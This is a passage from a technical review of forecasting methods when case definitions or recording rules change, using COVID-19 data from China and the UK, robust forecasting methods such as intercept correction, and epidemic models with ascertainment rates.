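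Converted figures also have to add up. The shares of people who give each answer must total 100%, so van den Brakel and Roels force the jumps to sum to zero, which also makes each estimate more precise. Subtracting a jump of three points from a share of 2% would give a negative number, and modelling logarithms of ratios between the shares prevents this. Jumps estimated separately for each region also won't add up to the national jump. The proposed remedy spreads the discrepancy across the estimates according to their precision, so the most uncertain regional figures change most.

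### China's seven case definitions

An epidemic has no stable level to compare before and after, so a step term has to sit on top of a growth curve. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, used this approach for mainland China, where the National Health Commission issued seven versions of its case definition in seven weeks:

| Version | In force, 2020 | Main change | Estimated rise in the share of infections detected |
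|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–17 January | Required a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs and a full genetic sequence | – |
| 2 | 18–21 January | Dropped failed antibiotic treatment as a condition; accepted PCR tests | 7.1 times (4.8–10.9) |
| 3 | 22–26 January | Changed only the severity categories | None assumed |
| 4 | 27 January–3 February | Accepted links to other affected areas; required fewer clinical signs | 2.8 times (1.9–4.2) |
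| 5 | 4–17 February | Allowed diagnosis from chest images in Hubei | 4.2 times (2.6–7.3) |
| 6 | 18 February–2 March | Removed that category | Not estimated |
| 7 | From 3 March | Accepted antibody tests | Not estimated |

The model assumes that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of 23 January and then changed to a different constant rate. Each new definition multiplies the share of infections detected by a factor. Because cases were dated by when people fell ill, a new definition could also add patients who had fallen ill earlier but were not yet recorded. Tsang and colleagues therefore let each factor take effect gradually over the ten days before the change. They fitted separate growth rates for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, but used the same factors everywhere.

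Multiplied together, the three factors imply that version 5 detected about 83 times the share of infections that version 1 did. If version 5 had applied from the start, with enough laboratory capacity, China would have confirmed an estimated 232,000 cases by 20 February (95% interval 161,000–359,000), 127,000 of them in Wuhan. The reported number for China was 55,508.

The steps also distort the growth rate. If infections grow by 0.08 a day on the logarithmic scale, they multiply by e^0.8, or 2.2, in ten days. A 2.8-fold rise in detection during those ten days makes recorded cases multiply by 6.2 instead, which looks like growth of 0.18 a day. The estimates for the period before 23 January show errors of about this size:

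| | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate, adjusted for definitions | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Daily growth rate, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Doubling time in days, adjusted | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Doubling time in days, unadjusted | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Over two weeks, the number of cases would triple at Wuhan's adjusted growth rate but increase eightfold at the unadjusted rate. The adjustment lowers the estimated reproduction number at the start of the outbreak from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

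These results depend heavily on the assumption of smooth exponential growth. The estimated factors would include any real acceleration near a change of definition. The lockdowns also came four days before version 4, so the model has to separate a fall in transmission from a rise in detection. Allowing 15 days of backfill instead of ten raised the estimate for 20 February to 253,000 cases and widened its interval to 158,000–436,000.

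The factor of 4.2 for version 5 is the hardest to interpret. The diagnoses from chest images that caused Hubei's one-day jump applied only in that province, and Tsang and colleagues fitted laboratory-confirmed cases, so much of the factor probably reflects growing laboratory capacity. The model cannot separate that growth from the effect of the definition's wording. This matters little for correcting past counts, but it makes the factor unsafe to reuse in another country that adopts the same wording.

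Other evidence supports a large early rise. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that the share of cases detected rose from 3.5% before 19 January to 36.6% afterwards, about a tenfold increase. It allows for only one change, so it can't confirm the two later factors. The study of social media reports described earlier treated all but one of the revisions as minor. If doctors took up each definition gradually, both views fit the same counts and differ only in how fast infections were really growing.

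### UK cases rebuilt from deaths

The last method leaves the faulty series aside and works backwards from one that the recording problem affected less. Doornik and colleagues apply it to the UK's first wave, when few people could get a test. They start from the ratio they had suggested for forecasting deaths:

m(t) = d(t) / i(t − 14)

Here d(t) is the day's deaths and i(t − 14) is the number of cases recorded 14 days before. Rearranging gives i(t − 14) = d(t) / m(t). If 800 people die on a day and 4,000 cases were recorded two weeks earlier, the ratio is 20%, far higher than the risk of dying from an infection. If the ratio would have been 10% with adequate testing, the rebuilt number of cases is 8,000. Doornik and colleagues drew a lower path for the UK's ratio during the first wave and divided deaths by it. Their rebuilt series peaks about two weeks earlier than the recorded one and twice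 as high.

The earlier peak is plausible, because testing was expanding as infections fell, which kept recorded cases rising for longer. The peak's height depends on the chosen path, since halving the assumed ratio doubles the rebuilt cases. Doornik and colleagues call their path hypothetical and give no interval for the result. They accept that the rebuilt series attributes most of the gap to a lack of testing, but think it is probably closer to the truth than the official figures.

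The method also assumes a fixed 14-day delay, a consistent count of deaths and a stable mix of patients. Britain changed its definition of a COVID-19 death in August 2020, so deaths before and after the change must first be counted the same way. The mix of patients can matter even more. Doornik and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.03% of infected students die, compared with roughly 1% of all infected people. If 10,000 people with a 1% risk and 10,000 students catch the virus, about 103 people die. Dividing by 1% gives 10,300 infections instead of 20,000, so the method misses nearly all the students.

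Using the ratio to rebuild cases is safer over a short gap. In autumn 2020 a spreadsheet error lost about 16,000 English cases for a week, and Doornik and colleagues suggest the ratio could fill such a gap. A forecaster could measure the ratio just before and just after the error and interpolate between them, instead of choosing a path for the ratio over a whole wave.

The most recent 14 days of cases cannot be rebuilt this way because the deaths have not happened yet, and a short-term forecast of cases relies most on those days. Rebuilt cases are also no use for testing a forecast of deaths. They are calculated from the deaths, so a model that multiplies them by the same ratio will reproduce the deaths exactly, even if the ratio is wrong.

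## Forecasting methods that recover quickly after a change

A forecaster who has missed a change of definition, or has no bridging factor yet, still has to issue the next forecast. Some methods recover quickly because they estimate the current level from the last few records instead of a long-run mean. They miss the change itself, but their forecasts soon move to the new level. Econometricians call these robust forecasting methods. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues compare them to insurance, because the forecaster accepts noisier forecasts in ordinary times to avoid a long series of errors in the same direction after a break.

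### Adding back the latest error

Intercept correction keeps the old model and shifts its next forecast by the size of its latest miss. If today is day T, the autoregression with the old mean μ missed today's count by

e(T) = y(T) − μ − ρ(y(T−1) − μ)

Adding this error to tomorrow's forecast, ŷ(T+1), gives

ŷ(T+1) = μ + ρ(y(T) − μ) + e(T) = y(T) + ρ(y(T) − y(T−1))

Adding the error to the old forecast cancels the mean, because the forecast contains μ(1 − ρ) and the error contains −μ(1 − ρ). The corrected forecast is therefore the same whether the forecaster thinks the long-run level is 1,000 or 1,400.

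Differencing the fitted model leads to the same formula. The forecaster estimates ρ from the whole history and then subtracts yesterday's equation from today's, which removes every constant term. The resulting equation forecasts tomorrow's change as ρ times today's change. Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are also equivalent for equilibrium-correcting models.

The no-change forecast is even simpler. It uses today's count for every future day: ŷ(T+h) = y(T). The table shows each method's next-day forecast in the running example, without noise. The count jumps from 1,000 to 1,400 on day 1, either as a step change or as a one-off outlier.

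| Method | Step change, forecast made on day 1 | Step change, made on day 2 | Outlier, made on day 1 | Outlier, made on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,000 |
| No change | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Intercept correction | 1,720 | 1,400 | 1,720 | 680 |
| Outcome | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Intercept correction is exactly right from day 2 of the step change, but on day 1 it overshoots by 320 because the formula extrapolates the jump of 400 as if it will continue. The seven-day forecast is about 2,660, a much larger overshoot. After an outlier, the method is wrong twice, and the seven-day forecast made on day 2 is −264 cases.

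If infections themselves move to a higher mean, the count reaches only 1,080 on the first day. Intercept correction then forecasts 1,144 for the second day, which equals the expected count, while the no-change forecast is 64 too low. So intercept correction works better after a real shift, and the no-change forecast works better after a new counting rule. On the first day, the forecaster often cannot tell whether the cause is a real shift, a new counting rule or a measurement error. Castle and colleagues point out that the corrections for an error and for a break go in opposite directions, so the wrong one makes the forecast worse.

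Differencing also repairs the weekly admissions model, which ties admissions to cases. In logarithms, its forecast becomes

Δâ(T+1) = Δa(T) + α[(c(T) − a(T)) − (c(T−1) − a(T−1))]

Last week's growth in admissions replaces γ, and last week's ratio of cases to admissions replaces μ. When the wider definition raises cases from 2,000 to 2,800, the first forecast is still 214 admissions instead of 200, because the ratio has just jumped. A week later the ratio has stopped changing, so the forecast returns to 200, whereas the old model would keep forecasting 214.

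### What the insurance costs

If the definition has not changed, the no-change forecast is less accurate than the model because it does not account for the series' tendency to return to its mean. Its error variance h days ahead is 2 / (1 + ρ^h) times the model's. With ρ = 0.8, that is 11% higher one day ahead and about 65% higher seven days ahead.

Intercept correction increases the error variance more. Its one-day error is tomorrow's noise minus today's, so the variance doubles. Seven days ahead, the variance is almost seven times that of the uncorrected model, because a chance error today shifts the forecast for every later day.

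Castle and colleagues reduce this cost by averaging. For the autoregression, their smoothed forecast is

ŷ(T+1) = A + ρ(y(T) − B)

where A is the average of the last r counts, including today's, and B is the average of the r counts ending yesterday. With r = 1 this is intercept correction, and when r spans the whole history it is close to the original model. In between, it amounts to adding the average of the last r errors instead of the latest one. With r = 7, the one-day variance is only a seventh higher than the model's.

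The next table gives the typical (root mean square) error once the change is more than a week old, with a noise standard deviation of 70:

| Method | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, mean still 1,000 | 106 | 336 |
| Model with the correct mean | 70 | 114 |
| No change | 74 | 147 |
| Latest error added | 99 | 299 |
| Average of the last seven errors added | 75 | 155 |

The other methods are unbiased at this stage, while the old model has biases of 80 and 316. However, a correction based on a single day is so noisy that it is hardly better than the old model over a week. The smoothed correction is far better, but it takes a week to settle because its average includes the first day's error of 400 for seven days. As a result, its one-day forecasts drift from 23 too low on day 1 to 46 too high on day 7.

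At every horizon, the no-change forecast beats the old model whenever the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series, which here is about 117 cases a day. A redefinition that adds 40% to a count of 1,000 exceeds this threshold, but one that adds 5% does not.

Castle and colleagues tested the methods on UK output growth from the start of 2008 to mid-2011, using models estimated on data up to 2007. Intercept correction cut the typical error of an autoregression for annual growth from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. Differencing a joint model of growth, inflation and interest rates cut its error from 2.04 to 1.14. In forecasts of unemployment for 2009–2014, where the level did not shift, intercept correction raised the error of an equilibrium-correcting model from 1.08 to 1.37. The samples are small, with 13 or 14 quarters for growth and six years for unemployment. Castle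 and colleagues used one data version for output because changes of method between versions would have looked like breaks in the economy, so the results concern real shifts rather than new recording rules.

### Shorter histories

Instead of correcting the forecast, a forecaster can re-estimate the mean from recent data. Eklund and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. A rolling window averages the last m records and ignores the rest:

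μ̂ = [y(T) + y(T−1) + … + y(T−m+1)] / m

Exponential weighting keeps every record but gives older ones less weight:

μ̂ = Σ λ(1 − λ)^(T−t) y(t)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older records lose influence on the forecast. A forecaster who does not want to choose a window can average the forecasts from every possible window, from the latest record alone to the whole history.

The old mean leaves a rolling window completely after m days. Under exponential weighting its share after k days is (1 − λ)^k, so it fades but never quite disappears. Thirty days after the change in the running example, with 100 days of older records and ρ held at 0.8, the estimates are:

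| Records used | Estimated mean | Shortfall of the seven-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 130 days | 1,092 | 243 |
| Last 60 days | 1,200 | 158 |
| Average over all windows | 1,226 | 137 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.05 | 1,314 | 68 |
| Last 20 days | 1,400 | 0 |

The 20-day window is best here because it happens to fit inside the 30 days of new data. It is also the noisiest, with a standard error of about 69 when the noise standard deviation is 70, compared with 30 for a 130-day mean.

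Eklund and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation where the level shifts once, at period 110, and the forecasts cover periods 100 to 150. The table gives each method's typical error relative to a model that uses all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. Shift sizes are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
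| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, average of λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Wait for an alarm, then change model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The method in the last row uses a CUSUM chart to detect a break. Five periods after an alarm, the forecaster starts to move weight from the full-sample model to one estimated only on data since the alarm, and completes the move over about 20 periods. This almost never makes forecasts worse but improves them little, because alarms come late and the new model is estimated on few records. Eklund and colleagues prefer methods that adapt without an alarm. They find averaging over windows the safest, as it raises forecast error by about 1% when there is no shift and lowers it by about a fifth after a large one.

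Averaging forecasts from different models can also help, because a shift does not push all the forecasts in the same direction. In the running example, two weeks ahead, the old autoregression forecasts 1,018 and the growth method 2,740. Their average, 1,879, is 479 too high, a much smaller error than the growth method's but a larger one than the autoregression's. In the test on UK output growth, the average of 12 forecasts beat most of them but was never among the best two.

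### The Oxford method step by step

The Oxford forecasters combined several of these ideas in their automated program. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, describe the first version, and Castle and colleagues set out the later one in their paper on robust forecasts in the pandemic. For each country, the later program works as follows:

1. It takes the logarithm of the running total of cases or deaths, after adding one so that a zero causes no trouble. It then splits the result into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder: log(Y(t) + 1) = trend + weekly pattern + remainder.
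2. To find the trend, it cuts the series into overlapping windows and lets a straight line bend at any date in each one. The search resembles the one for steps, and it keeps only bends that pass a strict significance test. Averaging the fitted lines from all the windows that cover a date gives the trend on that date.
3. The weekly pattern comes from terms for the days of the week and from waves that repeat every week and half-week. The same search decides which to keep, and the pattern can change over time. The first version had no weekly pattern.
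4. A method named Cardt forecasts the trend and the remainder separately, while the program repeats the latest weekly pattern.
5. The program adds the three parts together and converts the sum back from logarithms.

Cardt stands for "calibrated average of rho, delta and THIMA", and combines those three simple forecasts. Delta projects the average recent change, after removing the largest changes and damping the rest. Rho is an autoregression. If its estimated coefficient ρ is close to 1, it switches to forecasting changes, and then has no long-run mean to return to. THIMA projects half the recent trend and adds a form of intercept correction. Cardt averages the three, treats the result as data, and fits a richer autoregression to the extended series. The fitted values for the future days are the final forecast.

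Delta drops the largest changes, which is particularly useful after a redefinition because a one-day jump no longer counts as growth. THIMA halves the trend, which also limits the error. But the first version of the program applied Cardt to the daily changes in the trend as well, and averaged the two results, because a growing epidemic needs a forecast that can accelerate. As a result, it tended to overshoot when an epidemic turned. For the week to 11 April 2020, it forecast 8,457 deaths in the UK, and the outcome was 5,562.

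The website also showed a second forecast, which averaged versions that used data up to each of the last four days. The program shifted this average to pass through the latest record, an intercept correction of the level. A wide gap between the two forecasts suggested a sudden recent change.

The team wrote on VoxEU in spring 2020 that the next forecast after a switch in the recording basis "will obviously be incorrect", but that updating would quickly put later ones back on track. Their example of such a recovery is Italian deaths in March 2020, although the change there was a real acceleration in deaths, not a new definition. The outcomes moved outside the 80% interval of one forecast after two days, while the forecast made a day later was close to the path that deaths then followed.

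### How accurate the Oxford forecasts were

Castle and colleagues compared their forecasts of UK totals with those of two American groups. Los Alamos National Laboratory used a statistical model of the infection rate, and the comparison covers 51 forecasts at each horizon between 30 April and 28 October 2020. IHME, the research centre at the University of Washington, combined transmission and statistical models, and its comparison covers 18 forecasts between 10 April and 2 August. Errors are percentages of the running total. The root mean square error gives more weight to large misses than the mean absolute error does.

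| Series and rival | Days ahead | Mean absolute error, rival | Mean absolute error, Oxford | Root mean square error, rival | Root mean square error, Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Los Alamos | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Deaths, Los Alamos | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| | 7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
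| Deaths, IHME | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| | 7 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 11.0 | 7.3 |

The Oxford forecasts were consistently better than IHME's. They were about as good as Los Alamos's for cases and seemed clearly better for deaths up to three days ahead.

The comparison does not separate days when the definition changed from other days, but a rough calculation suggests that the changes account for most of the error in some of its results. On 2 July the UK case total fell by about 30,000, so any forecast made the day before was roughly 10.7% too high. If a team made 51 forecasts and all but that one were perfect, its root mean square error would be 10.7 / √51, or 1.5, which is the one-day figure for both teams. Two such misses would have given 2.1. So both teams probably missed once and then recovered. The Oxford team had claimed this quick recovery for its own method, but Los Alamos seems to have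 recovered just as fast.

The apparent lead for deaths may have a similar cause. The 28-day limit introduced on 12 August made earlier forecasts of the total about 13% too high, and a single miss of that size contributes 1.8 to the error. The Los Alamos error is 1.8 one day ahead, while the Oxford error jumps from 0.4 to 1.9 between three and four days ahead. The Oxford forecasts in the comparison probably happened not to span 12 August at horizons of up to three days.

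Errors also look small as a share of a running total. A 1% error in the UK's total deaths in August 2020 was about 410 deaths, as many as England had recorded in three weeks of July under the new definition. An article for The Conversation cites a forecast of just under 272,000 UK cases for 30 May, only 0.3% below the outcome of 272,826, but nearly all those cases were already in the total when the team made the forecast on 22 May. The first paper reports errors in weekly deaths for several countries as a share of both the running total and the week's new deaths. In the week to 25 April 2020, the average Oxford error was 7% of the running total but 27% of new deaths.

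The intervals were less reliable than the central forecasts. An 80% interval should miss 20% of outcomes. In the Los Alamos comparison, the Oxford intervals for deaths were much too wide one day ahead, missing only 4% of outcomes, and about right seven days ahead, missing 18%. Earlier in the pandemic they had been too narrow, containing only 60% of 104 weekly outcomes. IHME's 95% intervals missed 7 of 18 outcomes (39%) one day ahead, though this is a small sample.

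### When detected steps make forecasts worse

Forecasters can also look for past steps and put them in the model, but this can make forecasts worse, as it did when seven indicators were added to the monthly UK GDP model, even though they improved its fit. The indicators' dates suggest one reason. The level that the model carried into 2021 depended almost entirely on November 2020, when England was in lockdown, because the last step ended in October and December had its own indicator.

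In their 2024 paper, Castle and colleagues tested another explanation, a change in ρ that steps alone cannot capture. Their remedy is to multiply each detected step S(τ, t) by the previous value of the series:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁y(t−1) + φS(τ, t) + δS(τ, t)y(t−1) + noise

If only the level changed, φ should survive the significance tests. If ρ changed, δ should. They tried this on 10,000 simulated series of 45 observations, each with a shift after observation 30 that reversed after observation 40. The table gives the typical error one step ahead, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

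| Model | No shift | Level shifts, ρ constant | ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoregression | 0.98 | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| With detected steps | 1.01 | 1.10 | 3.45 |
| With steps and their products | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| Any of these, differenced after fitting | 1.23–1.25 | 1.31–1.38 | 1.34–1.37 |

Adding steps to the model works very well when only the level moves, but does worse than ignoring the shift when ρ moves. Forecasting five periods ahead after the level shifts, Cardt had a typical error of 4.98, compared with 1.94 for the model with steps. After differencing, it hardly matters which model the forecaster started from.

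Multiplying a step by a variable in the model also helped with real data. In a model of annual UK unemployment since 1862, the forecast error was 0.67 percentage points without indicators, 0.65 with steps, and 0.40 with one step, ending in 1974, multiplied by the previous unemployment rate. But this method did not fix the GDP forecasts that had prompted the research. Dropping all the steps and marking only March and April 2020 as one-off months worked for those forecasts, a choice that came from a separate study of quarterly data. Castle and colleagues conclude that the lockdowns had not changed the dynamics, and that modelling often needs judgement.

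A new definition that multiplies every count by the same factor belongs in the middle column of the table, where steps do well. A definition that adds a separate group of patients, such as people with colds, can also change ρ, because colds follow their own pattern over time. If the forecaster doesn't know which kind of change it is, differencing is the safer choice.

### Learned forecasters

Neural networks trained on large collections of series now compete with these formulas. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the newest kind, foundation models, which forecast a series that is new to them from its history, without re-estimating any parameters. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, three of them had lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline in the comparison. However, a benchmark-wide average does not show how a model behaves in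 the days after a step.

These models store no mean for the user's series, so there is no old mean to correct. They get the level from the history the user supplies, which contains both the old and the new level after a redefinition. The forecaster can therefore apply the same remedies to that history, by cutting off the older records or converting them with a bridging factor. Cutting them off leaves the model with less evidence about seasons and normal variation.

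Direct tests of level shifts are fairly new. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) set out to test foundation models across structural breaks and data versions in economic series, and described their abilities in macroeconomics as largely unexplored. In artificial tests, switching on a break can also change the random series underneath. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *SynForecast* by keeping the underlying series fixed and adding the shift on top, so any extra error comes from the shift. They use this program to compare automatic exponential smoothing, a small neural network and a method that repeats last season's values. In their separate tests on real series from the M4 forecasting competition, a classical method had the lowest error in nine of ten settings, but those tests used small models and so provide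 little evidence about large pretrained ones. At least one large model, Google's TimesFM, was trained partly on about three million artificial series built from components that included step functions.

Updating a learned model after a shift does not always help. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), which tests pretrained models with frozen parameters on traffic-speed data, cites studies in which continual updating gave worse forecasts than leaving the model unchanged. Updating also did worse when successive records were strongly correlated, as daily case counts are.

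*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which tracked forecasts of processor and memory use on eight machines, recommends retraining. For memory, accuracy declined gradually on five machines and fell suddenly on two. One processor series changed drastically and later returned to its original state. Retraining lets a model follow both changes, but a model retrained just before the return would have learned a level that was about to disappear. The no-change forecast has the same problem after an outlier.

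## Models that represent the recording process

A no-change forecast recovers from a redefinition without modelling it. That is enough for forecasting next week's published count, but a health service also needs to know how many people are infected and how many will need beds. Some epidemic models therefore have two parts, one for how the infection spreads and one for how infections are recorded. If the second part is right, a new testing rule changes the forecast of recorded cases but not the forecast of infections.

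### An epidemic part and a recording part

In the simplest version, the number of new infections on day t is

I(t) = β(t) × X(t) × S(t) / N

Here X(t) is the number of infectious people, S(t) is the number who can still catch the virus, N is the population, and β(t) is the number of people each infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recording part turns infections into published cases:

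C(t) = θ(t) × Σ_q f(q) I(t − q)

where θ(t) is the ascertainment rate and f(q) is the probability that someone who tests positive does so q days after infection. Hospital admissions have a similar equation, with the risk of admission h in place of θ and a longer delay. The forecaster looks for values of β, θ and h that reproduce the published series, runs the transmission equation forward, and applies the ascertainment rate expected under the rule then in force.

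The rate can depend on the day of the test or the day of infection. If community testing opens on a Monday, people infected the week before can use it at once, so θ should depend on the test date, as it does above. A new variant, however, changes the risk of severe illness only for people who catch it. *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023* (Birrell, Blake and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets the risk of admission or death by the day of infection, which spreads the effect of any change over the following weeks.

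### Three ways to let the rate change

Case counts alone cannot separate θ from I, so the forecaster has to restrict how θ may move, add a second series, or both. There are three common choices:

| Ascertainment rate | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps by an unknown factor on a known date | The rate is constant before and after | The date, and either a reference series or a smooth epidemic on both sides of it |
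| Drifts slowly | The rate moves only a little each week | A reference series that continues throughout |
| Depends on the number of tests | Infected people stay equally more likely than others to get tested | Daily counts of all tests, including negative ones |

When the date of the change is known, the model estimates one extra number, the factor by which θ changes. This serves as a bridging factor. If clinics adopt the rule gradually, a ramp fits better than a jump. Birrell and colleagues use a ramp for the fatality risk, which can move to a new level about every 100 days. Each move takes 30 days and follows a straight line on the logistic scale, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1. If a testing rule raised θ from 10% to 25%, a similar ramp would reach 16% on day 15.

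Letting the recording rate drift over time suits unannounced changes. *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis for Modeling SARS-CoV-2 Transmission* (2023) fitted a model to data from Greece up to the end of 2021 and estimated that the share of infections recorded rose from about a quarter to nearly three quarters as tests and self-tests became widely available.

The University of Virginia's model, UVA-adaptive, takes the drift from antibody surveys. The university ran it for Virginia's health department, the US Department of Defense and the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which worked in line with the CDC. Porebski, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility*, divide the confirmed cases between two surveys by the infections that the surveys imply:

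θ = [confirmed cases between surveys] / [population × rise in the share ever infected]

In a state of 8 million people, a rise from 10% to 12% means 160,000 infections. If the state confirmed 40,000 cases in that time, θ is 25%. If each survey is accurate to within half a percentage point, the rise could be from about 1.3 to 2.7 points, and θ could be from about 19% to 38%.

From October 2021 the Virginia team also lowered θ to allow for home tests, using a survey of how many people took them. If as many people test at home as at official sites, and the same share test positive, the adjustment halves θ. The adjustment assumes that home tests replace official ones, so the total share of infections found by either kind of test stays the same.

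*Using real-time ascertainment rate estimate from infection and hospitalization dataset* (Přibylová, Eclerová and colleagues, 2023) estimates the Czech ascertainment rate almost in real time from positive tests and hospital admissions. Admissions data are available sooner than antibody surveys, but the method needs an up-to-date estimate of the risk that an infected person is admitted. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* estimates that this risk in England fell from 2.6% in 2020 to 0.76% in late 2021 and early 2022. A model that kept 2.6% would underestimate infections by a factor of 3.4 and overestimate the ascertainment rate by the same factor, so a true rate of 30% would come out above 100%.

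The third choice is to make the rate depend on testing. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* does this for US states by fitting daily tests as well as deaths and cases. It calibrates the relation on random surveys in Indiana and Ohio and applies it to every state, which assumes that testing worked similarly elsewhere. *Correcting the reproduction number for time-varying tests* proposes a correction for test volumes and applies it to France.

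In simulations where new testing criteria changed the share of infections found, Pitzer and colleagues recovered the correct reproduction number by fitting the total number of people tested. When it was unclear whether the criteria or the number of tests had changed, fitting positives and totals separately gave a range for the reproduction number. Fitting either series did not correct for a change in the delay before results were reported.

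Many models use the share of tests that are positive, which avoids treating every extra test as evidence of infection. This share can still mislead when the mix of people tested changes. In the earlier example, positivity fell from 17% to 9% because a new rule made infected people only 10 times as likely as others to be tested, instead of 20 times. A model that still uses 20 would estimate that 0.5% of people are infected, half the true figure, while a model that uses counts at a fixed θ may show a surge because of the same rule change. The debiasing method described earlier reduces this risk by estimating how much more likely infected people are to be tested. Inside a standard epidemic model, the method gave local reproduction numbers that generally agreed with those published by Imperial College London, although the two used different data and models.

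### A rate that is too rigid, or too free

Suppose recorded cases rise from 1,000 to 2,500 a day within a week. The model starts from 10,000 infections a day and a rate of 10%. It expects the logarithm of infections to change by about 0.3 in a typical week (a standard deviation), and the logarithm of θ by some other amount, s. Ignoring delays and noise, the best estimate divides the rise between the two in proportion to their variances:

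change in log I = [0.3² / (0.3² + s²)] × log 2.5

The last column shows the forecast if infections grow by the same factor again and θ stays at its new value.

| Typical weekly change allowed in θ (s) | Estimated infections a day | Estimated θ | Forecast of cases a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed rate) | 25,000 | 10% | 6,250 |
| 0.1 | 22,800 | 11% | 5,700 |
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 16% | 3,950 |
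| 0.6 | 12,000 | 21% | 3,000 |

If wider testing caused the whole rise, there are still 10,000 infections a day and next week's count is 2,500. In that case, the fixed-rate model treats the extra testing as extra transmission and forecasts a large wave. If the wave is real and continues, next week's count is 6,250, and the most flexible model wrongly attributes most of the rise to testing. It also predicts that this week's infections will lead to 240 admissions a day, when the actual number will be 500. All four versions reproduce the 2,500 cases exactly, so the quality of the fit cannot show which is right.

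A fixed rate also causes errors that persist, because the model keeps a running total of who is immune. In a region of 10 million people, none of them immune at first, 10,000 infections a day for 100 days after the rule change would infect one million people, but the fixed-rate model would count 2.5 million. It would estimate that 75% of people are still susceptible instead of 90%, so it would need a β that is 20% too high to explain steady cases. Any scenario for reopening schools would then start from the wrong immunity and transmission rate.

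A second series should reveal the mistake, but only if the model can adjust θ. Suppose the model keeps θ at 10% and also fits the 200 daily admissions, with a 2% risk of admission. If it treats both counts as Poisson, the best-fitting number of infections is (2,500 + 200) / (0.10 + 0.02) = 22,500. The cases dominate the fit because there are more of them. The model then expects 450 admissions a day, more than twice the actual number. If θ is free, the admissions imply 10,000 infections, and the cases then imply that θ is 25%. Chance variation in the 200 admissions leaves a range for θ of about 22% to 29%.

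If a model lets severity vary as well as the ascertainment rate, a change in recording can again look like a real change in severity. *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England* describes a model with adjustable multipliers on the rates of death, hospital admission, and ordinary and intensive-care bed occupancy. The multipliers vary continuously in each region to fit the model's output to the data, and projections hold them at their last values. The multiplier for deaths peaked in the first wave and again in the Alpha wave of winter 2020–21, when hospitals were under strain, so it probably reflected a real change in severity. But the same multiplier would also absorb a new definition of a COVID-19 death, and the close fit would not reveal the change.

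### How official models in England treated community testing

The UK government's modelling advisory group, SPI-M, combined several teams' work into estimates of the reproduction number and eight-week projections of admissions, hospital beds and deaths. Three of the contributing models treated the spread of community testing differently.

The University of Warwick's model at first left out community tests because Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak*, considered case counts "highly biased by the testing protocols". They fitted the model to hospital admissions, bed occupancy, deaths and antibody tests from blood donors, and assumed Poisson errors for the hospital and death counts. Later they added community tests, first as the number of positives and then as the share positive, because they thought changes in testing behaviour were less likely to distort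 the share.

By late May 2020 the Warwick team had noticed that the hospital admissions series combined inpatients who tested positive with people who had tested positive before they arrived. A growing share of the second group had been admitted for something else. For London on 10 June, removing the second group lowered the estimated growth rate slightly and the estimated number of new infections much more. A roughly steady change in θ has the same effect. The team also had to stop fitting the number of occupied beds, because nobody could split that number in the same way.

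Public Health England and the University of Cambridge ran a second model from March 2020 to March 2023. Birrell and colleagues never used case counts, because test availability and behaviour kept changing and officials sent extra tests to places with outbreaks. They began with deaths and antibody data, but by 19 August 2020 there were fewer than five deaths a day nationwide. They added the ONS's random-sample infection survey, and later hospital admissions. The death counts also depended on testing, because they included only people with a positive test. When most free testing ended on 1 April 2022, the team preferred admissions to deaths, because hospitals continued to test.

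The admissions series came from two sources. One was complete but reported patients only after they left hospital, and the other was a daily return from hospitals. The team switched from the first to the second at 5 May 2021, when the two had agreed most closely over a sustained period. This avoided the need for a bridging factor, but it works only if the sources agree at some point.

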